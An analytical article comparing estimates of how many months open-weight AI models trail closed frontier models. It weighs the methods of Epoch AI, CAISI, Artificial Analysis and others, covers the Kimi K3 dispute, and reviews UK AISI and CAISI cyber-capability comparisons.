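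Ihle counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, however many targets they share, and dates each lag by the open model's release. That leaves about 110 lags, from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The average lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has since grown on both the public and the private benchmarks, so a fault in one or two tests probably isn't the cause.

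Counting this way gives longer lags than comparing each new open model with the closed model it equals. Suppose closed models reach 35% on a test in January and 55% in July, while the best open model stays at 25% until October and then jumps to 55%. The new open model is three months behind, because a closed model scored 55% in July. Ihle would record two lags, nine months for the targets up to 35% and three months for the higher ones, which average six. The average is more useful for somebody who wants to know how long open models took to match each score. This way of counting is also why Kimi K2.5 has a lag of about ten months at one target on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract visual puzzles, although the model was closer to the frontier than that.

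### What could be wrong with the thresholds

The data probably overstate the lag. Scores vary by chance, and the first model to reach a target is often one that got lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. Most benchmarks have results for more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of an early lucky score.

Hosting can also lower scores. People who run private tests on Chinese open models often use an outside host that promises not to store the questions, instead of the developer's own service. Ihle does this for WeirdML, as do Epoch AI, for its private mathematics test FrontierMath, and METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Outside hosts may have small, hard-to-detect bugs that make a model perform slightly worse.

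Some private tests may also have leaked to closed developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and anyone testing a closed model on ARC-AGI has to send the puzzles to the developer's servers. Any help closed models got from this would lengthen the measured lag.

Ihle's method also assumes that each benchmark has scores for all the important models, which is rarely true. He had Claude Opus 4.7 reject targets that an untested model would probably have reached first, then overruled some of the rejections and kept those data points. These judgements could have moved the average in either direction, but he published the reasons for them, so others can check them.

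The public and private benchmarks differ in who does the testing as well as in secrecy, which makes their results harder to compare. A single organisation runs each private benchmark, but on six of the nine public ones, at least some scores come from the developers themselves or from outside submissions. If open developers report flattering scores, the 4-to-6-month figure underestimates the true lag, and part of the difference between the two groups comes from who did the testing.

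### Eleven months without matching o1

On WeirdML, a private test, open models still hadn't matched OpenAI's o1 eleven months after it first appeared. Models have to write code for 19 machine-learning tasks that are deliberately strange, so a familiar recipe is unlikely to work. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* follows the results up to the summer of 2025. DeepSeek R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out four months after o1-preview but didn't match o1 on these tasks. The May 2025 version of R1 got closer. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then scored about as well as DeepSeek, but no better.

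Epoch AI's three-month average for the same period leaves out cases like this one, where open models had not yet caught up. WeirdML tests only one kind of work and has few models at the top, so it can't establish the general lag. But its results do show that R1, which came out soon after o1-preview, appeared to catch up fully on some tests and not on others.

### How CAISI measures the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also measures the lag, but it compares American with Chinese models instead of closed with open ones. This makes little difference in practice. Ihle found that counting only Chinese open models gives almost the same lags from July 2024 onwards.

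Like Epoch, CAISI uses item response theory, but it works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It also leaves out α, so it assumes every question separates weak models from strong ones equally sharply. CAISI (2026) chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI weights all fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, equally, and does the same for the benchmarks within each field.

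CAISI reports capabilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of one to one, so a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%.

To turn these scores into months, CAISI draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measures the gap in time between the lines. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length. Straight lines smooth out the jumps from single releases, but they can only show a lag that is constant or changing at a steady rate.

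CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running the open models itself. It also repeated a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA Diamond, and got the same result, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On questions with short answers, it was close to GPT-5, a closed model released three months earlier. It scored 83.8% to GPT-5's 86.9% on GPQA, and 93.1% to 91.8% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. It was further behind on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%, and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, where it scored 56.2% to 63.0%.

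CAISI did not give a lag in months for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model still trailed GPT-5 on hacking and software, so it was at least three months behind in those areas.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, so the estimated lag was two or eight months depending on who chose the tests.

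CAISI's scores for four models, in per cent, show where the difference comes from.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
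| FrontierScience | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

"Semi-private" means that a few outside companies may have seen the questions. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

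V4 beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and is within a point of it on GPQA Diamond. It trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Over all the tests, CAISI rates V4 at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times V4's, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

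DeepSeek's V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the held-out PortBench. The larger gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek trained towards the public test, or that PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. The second explanation would also fit OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, which has almost the same two scores as V4. If V4 had an unusual advantage on public questions, it should beat GPT-5.4 mini by more on those than on PortBench. It does so in mathematics, by 3 to 7 points, but not on SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience or the hacking challenges. This comparison is weak evidence, because closed developers may train towards public questions too.

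CAISI's result depends partly on PortBench, a benchmark it wrote itself. It hasn't published the tasks, and in May had only promised a full description, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sensible or the marking fair. Publishing the tasks would make the test useless for its purpose, but a detailed description or an outside audit wouldn't. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which gives some protection against picking tests on which Chinese models do badly. The hacking benchmark is public, and V4 does about as badly on it.

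Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost closed. It also warns of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. The gap does almost vanish on tests like the three mathematics contests, where four models of very different ability all score 90% or more.

The choice of index can matter just as much for a single model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

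### What changed in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis has moved its index towards held-out tests in steps. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly maxed it out, and added AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work through long business projects. It said it gave held-out tests more weight to prevent gaming. On 27 October it announced version 5, which has two new benchmarks, three upgraded ones and, for the first time, most of the index based on private data.

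IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the gap's jump from 3 points to 12 as evidence that the new version removed points that models had gained from public question banks. The individual tests only partly support that explanation.

Five tests make up the 60% of the index with private questions or answers: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, a set of physics problems. The other 40% is public, including HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Yet HLE-Diamond has one of the widest gaps in the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. At a weight of 10%, it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models.

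K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, and both tests are also public. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and K3.1 Pro at 25.5%.

So the 12-point gap can't come from secrecy alone. Test difficulty also matters, as it did on the older version. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a 6-point gap in April between GPT-5.5 and the best open models, but the gap was much larger on the hardest tests. GPT-5.5 scored 27% on CritPt, while the three leading open models scored between 4% and 12%. On a difficult set of programming tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and the open models scored 43% to 46%.

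The 12-point gap on Version 5 can't be converted into months because only the newest models were re-scored for that version, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. Globaia replaced it with Epoch's index for that reason. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag doesn't contradict the 12-point gap, because it comes from the separate Progress Index, which covers models back to November 2022.

### Why the public tests show a shorter lag

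A model can do well on a public test without being equally good at the work the test is meant to measure. Its training data may contain the questions, or its developer may keep adjusting it until the score goes up, a practice called hill-climbing. The developer can also leave the worst results out of its announcement, which requires no special training. CAISI's comparison of its own tests with DeepSeek's can't separate selective reporting from the other two causes, because DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

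Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American closed companies do, because they want to appear right behind the best closed models. He also calls it naive to say that this is the only reason they look close, since the models are strong. That seems right for K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, given how they did on FrontierCode.

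Ihle speculates that there is a broader cause. Large closed companies have more varied data and more business customers whose use of a model shows where it fails. Smaller developers tend to train on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the tasks that make good benchmarks. An open model would then be weak on unfamiliar work whether or not the questions are secret. This would account for the wide gaps on HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science and CAISI's public hacking challenges, which training towards public tests doesn't explain well. It would also mean that the lag on real work is longer than the lag measured even on private tests.

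Some evidence suggests that open models are not generally weak on private tests. The investment firm Gradient cites Vals AI, a testing company that uses private questions written by experts in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Kimi K3 came third on its index, behind Claude Fable 5 at 75.1% and Claude Opus 5 at 74.8%.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also found a short lag on private material. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's task-length data and got a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. At those rates the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling and soon disappear.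 Ihle finds that the lag has been growing, so one of the two trends must be wrong, or at least temporary.

Evaluators' choices add differences unrelated to either explanation. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. For the same assessment, it switched off the outer safeguards on the strongest American models so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. Artificial Analysis tests models through their public interfaces, where a closed model may block a question, though it considers the effect on scores immaterial. On AA-Briefcase, all the AI judges are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three to limit each judge's preference for its own family, but this wouldn't remove any preference the judges share for the style of closed models.

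These choices can shift a lag by some months, but they don't explain the whole difference. CAISI ran V4 itself, confirmed that it worked properly and still found it about eight months behind. The most likely explanation is that familiar tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers train for those tests and partly because the leading models all score near the top. Secrecy can keep a test unfamiliar, and a new or very hard public test can also stay unfamiliar for a while.

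### Which measurement to use

Epoch's daily average measures how far behind the best open model was on a typical day. Ihle's thresholds show how long each level of capability stayed closed before an open model reached it, which is closer to what people preparing defences need to know. CAISI's trend lines show the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers over a fixed mix of fields. yaroslavvb's method of matching a new model's score dates only that model. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index is useful for comparing models today, but it doesn't measure the time lag.

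On work that developers couldn't prepare for, a lag of six to eight months looks more realistic than four. Ihle's range of eight to ten months on private tests is probably somewhat high, because outside hosting and lucky early scores both lengthen it. Hosting doesn't affect CAISI's figures of eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2. Epoch also gets six months without its allowance for ties.

| Method | Type of test | Date | Lag |
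|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, daily average, ties count as matches | combined index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same, open model must score higher | combined index | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Ihle, score thresholds | 9 public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Ihle, score thresholds | 8 private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8–10 months |
| WeirdML, wait for an open model to match o1 | one private benchmark | summer 2025 | over 11 months |
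| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | mostly public, two held-out or semi-private | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | mostly public, one held-out | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, score matching for GLM-5.2 | mostly public index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, trends fitted to METR data | private tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | combined index | November 2026 | 2.1 months |
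| Artificial Analysis, version 5 | 60% private | October 2026 | 12 points, no figure in months |

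## How the lag has moved from 2023 to 2026

Those estimates range from about two months to eleven, partly because people measured at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it may drop by months. Two accurate measurements taken a week apart can therefore differ by a factor of three.

### Fourteen records and six drops

The table lists every open model that set a new open record on the ECI between April 2024 and May 2026. The scores and release dates come from Epoch AI. The lag and score gap are as of each open model's release date, and the lag is calculated with no allowance for ties.

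| Open model | Released | ECI | First closed model as good | Lag (days) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.7 | GPT-4 | 401 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.4 | GPT-4 | 420 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 7 June 2024 | 125.7 | GPT-4 | 451 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 7.3 |
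| Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.2 | o1-mini | 91 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 105 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 34 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 162 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 100 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 | 6.0 |
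| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 243 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 6.1 |

The table starts in April 2024 because this edition of Epoch's data has no scores for closed models older than GPT-4. For the open models of 2023, we can only calculate a minimum lag. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was at least 272 days behind in December 2023.

Only six of the fourteen records shortened the lag. The other eight improved on the previous open model without passing another closed model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3 by less than a point but still fell short of o3, so the lag rose from 228 days the day before its release to 229 on release day. The lag grew to 285 days before Kimi K2.5 reduced it to 173.

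The size of a drop in the lag is a poor measure of how much the open model improved. Llama 3.1 405B beat the previous open record by 3.3 points and cut the lag from 496 days to 33, because closed models had barely improved in the year after GPT-4. R1 gained twice as many points but cut the lag by less, from 129 days to 34.

Release-day figures also understate the typical lag, because the lag grows between releases. Averaged over every day, it was 3.8 months from July 2024 to July 2025 and 6.4 months from then until the end of May 2026. The average for the full 22 months was 5.0 months.

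Near-misses account for some of this apparent two-thirds growth in the lag. V3.2 scored 0.8 points below o3 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, both well within the margin of error. Epoch, which allows for ties, reports a smaller rise, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months between January and May 2026, though its periods differ from the two above.

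### Other series

Raschka uses a different index and picks out major releases. Of the four that led the open field, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, which shows no trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, but it did not affect the overall lag because K3.1 Pro was already out.

His figure for R1 is 130 days, while the table's is 34. On his index, R1 was level with o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scored higher than both, so the table's count starts from the full o1, which came out in December.

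Raschka's series gives the lag only on release days, so it can understate the lag between them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Unless another open model beat K3 on that index in the meantime, the lag would have grown to 194 days by 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average over those 100 days would be nearly five months, compared with about three months and two months on the release days at either end.

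yaroslavvb tracked 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis index up to June 2026, and 23 of them set an open record. In that series the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since been between about 2 and 3.5 months. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the same score as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

I would not put much weight on the peak.

 

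The series scores every model on version 4.1 of the index, whose tests are hard enough for 2026 models, so older models bunch together near the bottom. yaroslavvb warns that this makes the order of the 2023 models noisy, and the problem probably extends into 2024. The index puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, while the ECI puts V3 six points higher, with a lag of only 105 days. The recent figures have the opposite weakness, because they rely largely on public tests. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

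SemiAnalysis argues that using one set of benchmarks across the whole history is a mistake, because each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its own time. It divides the history into three eras, uses a new set of tests for each, and measures how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

- In the early era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in July 2023 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B passed it a year later with 86. That is nearly 17 months after March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.
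- In the reasoning era, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and its May 2025 version closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview.
- In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. Its three data points fit that pattern, but each depends on a choice. Llama 2 70B scored 113.1 on the ECI, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 112.9, which would make the first catch-up far shorter than 17 months. In the third era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open models took six months to match it. The method also measures only how long open models take to match the era's first leader, which leaves out later models such as o3. That model came out seven months after o1-preview, and no open model matched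 it on the ECI for more than nine months.

Closed companies were also releasing models faster. SemiAnalysis gives the average time between leading releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals puts open models about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The lag therefore shrank in months but not in number of releases.

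In July 2026, Mozilla announced that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" because the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's September edition puts the best open model three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and the lag at 4.4 months. A small score gap can coexist with a lag of several months because a few points near the top of an index can take months to gain.

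### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The news site Axios covered it in *China just erased America's AI lead*, which relied mostly on evidence from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there on front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

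Moonshot claimed less than Axios did, saying in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, the list had no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents and hardly any serious mathematics.

Even Axios's evidence implies a lag. Opus 4.8 was 49 days old when Moonshot announced K3, so K3, which was slightly better than Opus 4.8, was up to seven weeks behind in general text and ahead only in one kind of programming.

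The replies put the overall lag at four to six months. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same two methods gave 1.5 and 2.9 months, so part of the disagreement was about which index to trust. K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which supported the longer estimates.

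In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the lag at no less than four months, with a best guess of six. Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and K3 probably does better on tests than in ordinary use. thezvi also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put K3 about eight months behind in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. K3 was closer in the later stages, partly because of distillation.

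Four to six months is the better-supported estimate of the lag, but the uncertainty is wider than that range. The 90% interval for K3's preliminary ECI runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, the low end corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end to less than three.

Axios also compared K3's lag with CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 and suggested that the American lead had collapsed. But Axios was comparing figures from two different methods and treating a release-day drop in the lag as a change in the trend. As thezvi writes, every day without a Chinese release makes China look "one day farther behind", and then a release makes it look as if China has caught up. K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the model was about as good as earlier progress would have predicted.

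thezvi did think the lag was at its lowest so far, down from about eight months when R1 came out, but added that "the months are denser now". If the frontier covers more ground in a month, a shorter lag can still be the same distance.

### The test of 2024

The fixed-lag and fixed-gap rules should make different predictions when the frontier speeds up, and one documented change of speed can be used to test them. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the frontier gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase at 90%, and notes that METR's data on task length show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

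If the lag is fixed, the score gap should have nearly doubled. If the score gap is fixed, the lag should have fallen by nearly half. If open models progress independently of closed ones, the lag should have grown.

| | Before: levels reached by GPT-4 | After: the eleven records from July 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag on release day | 13.9 months | 4.2 months | −70% |
| Average score gap on release day | 3.9 points | 5.5 points | +41% |

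Neither the score gap nor the lag stayed constant. The gap changed less, which favours the fixed-gap rule, but the lag fell by much more than that rule predicts. The "before" column also depends entirely on GPT-4, the closed model that all three open models in the column trailed. GPT-4 was a big jump followed by a year of almost no progress.

Neither rule fits the period after the change. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Both rules predict a steady lag when the frontier's speed is steady, yet the daily average lag rose from 3.8 months to 6.4. Something other than the frontier's speed can therefore change the lag by two or three months, as much as doubling the speed would change a five-month lag under the fixed-gap rule.

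From April 2024 to April 2026, the open record rose by 14.4 points a year and the closed record by 14.9. Whether open models sped up to reach that rate, as the frontier did, depends on which model the earlier period starts from. From Llama 2 70B, released on 18 July 2023, to Llama 3 70B the following April, the open record rose by 12.6 points a year, which would mean that open models hardly accelerated afterwards. But two days after Llama 2, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of it that scores three points higher. Starting from that model, the earlier rate was 8.4 points a year, which would mean that open models sped up by about 70%, not far short of the frontier's 90%.

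Reasoning models give a cleaner test of the fixed-lag rule, because both closed and open models made the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On 12 September 2024, o1-mini raised the closed record by 6.7 points. R1 raised the open record by the same amount 130 days later, which is almost exactly what the rule predicts for a single jump. The match in size is partly luck, since open models had also gained four points in between and o1 had by then raised the closed record again. This single case is still the best evidence that a sudden advance at the frontier reaches open models within months.

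The frontier also may not have sped up at all. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people design benchmarks around the models they have, so the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's data could come from a shared flaw in measurement. The scores are also less reliable further back. Epoch advises caution with anything before 2023, and the figure of 8 points a year is based partly on that period. If the acceleration was only in the tests, comparing the periods before and after it can't tell the rules apart.

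### Constant, shrinking or growing

From early 2024 to early 2025, the lag on the ECI shrank from more than a year to a few months, and SemiAnalysis also finds a large fall. Measuring from the end of training instead of from release would probably make the fall larger, because GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, while SemiAnalysis estimates that this gap was 114 days for the model behind Fable 5.

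The lag can be described as growing from mid-2025 to April 2026 on the ECI without ties and on Ihle's 17 benchmarks, though the yaroslavvb series doesn't show this growth. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro then shortened the lag again, to 64 days on Raschka's index in November, but two releases from one company are too few to call a trend.

The lag is constant only as a long-run average. Since July 2024 it has ranged from one to nine months on the ECI, averaging about five, and has returned to the middle of that range after each extreme. Five months is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for how long open models will take to reach a particular level, with an expected error of three or four months in either direction.

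Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. If the released models speed up as much, they will give a second chance to see whether the lag or the score gap holds steady. The answer would probably take a year or more of open releases, because the lag moves a lot even when the frontier's speed is steady.

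## How the lag differs between capabilities

Epoch AI's four-month average comes from an index that mixes mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, so the lag for a single ability can be much shorter or longer. Hacking, or cyber capability, has the most measurements, because two governments and several companies have compared open and closed models on it in 2026.

### Short tasks and long attacks

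The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

Each short task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It grades tasks by the experience a person would need:

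- 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge.
- 25 need one to three years in the field.
- 19 need three to ten years.
- 8 need more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran all 96 tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

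For the long attacks, experts build a simulated network with security flaws, and the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, longer than the four to seven months AISI gives as its main result.

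The long attacks look more like real intrusions, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks to test them on. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models. The lag has probably shortened since then, but the evidence comes from only two open models. AISI also measured the time between release dates, which leaves out how much the lag grows between open releases.

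AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get their best performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although tokens from open models cost much less. A full run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs, so at equal cost the lag would be shorter wherever extra attempts help.

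### A short lag with a wide score gap

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI therefore warns that its result doesn't predict whether later open models will make the same jumps.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Overall, it was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The lag on CAISI's tests was therefore four months in cyber capability and six months overall.

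CAISI's scores, in per cent, look quite different.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
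| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a computer. Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2. Hacking had one of the widest score gaps in the table, although its lag was shorter than the overall lag.

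Both results can be true because the frontier gained so much in hacking between February and April. By CAISI's dates, open models were fewer months behind in hacking than in science, even though the gap in scores was larger.

### What happened after the jump

Kimi K3 gave the first indication of whether open models would follow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the most recent closed models. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

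The two institutes did not give a lag in months, but we can estimate it roughly from their scores. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with a closed model from 5 February, and below GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7% and which OpenAI released on 23 April. If the July scores are comparable, K3 was between three and six months behind when its weights were due on 27 July. That is an ordinary lag, even though K3 scored less than half the leaders' 76%.

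The institutes based K3's overall cyber score, and therefore this estimate, on ExploitBench alone. They could run only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. In ExploitBench, the hardest and most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them on average.

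The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. This might explain K3's weakness at hacking, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which lagged less in cyber than it did overall.

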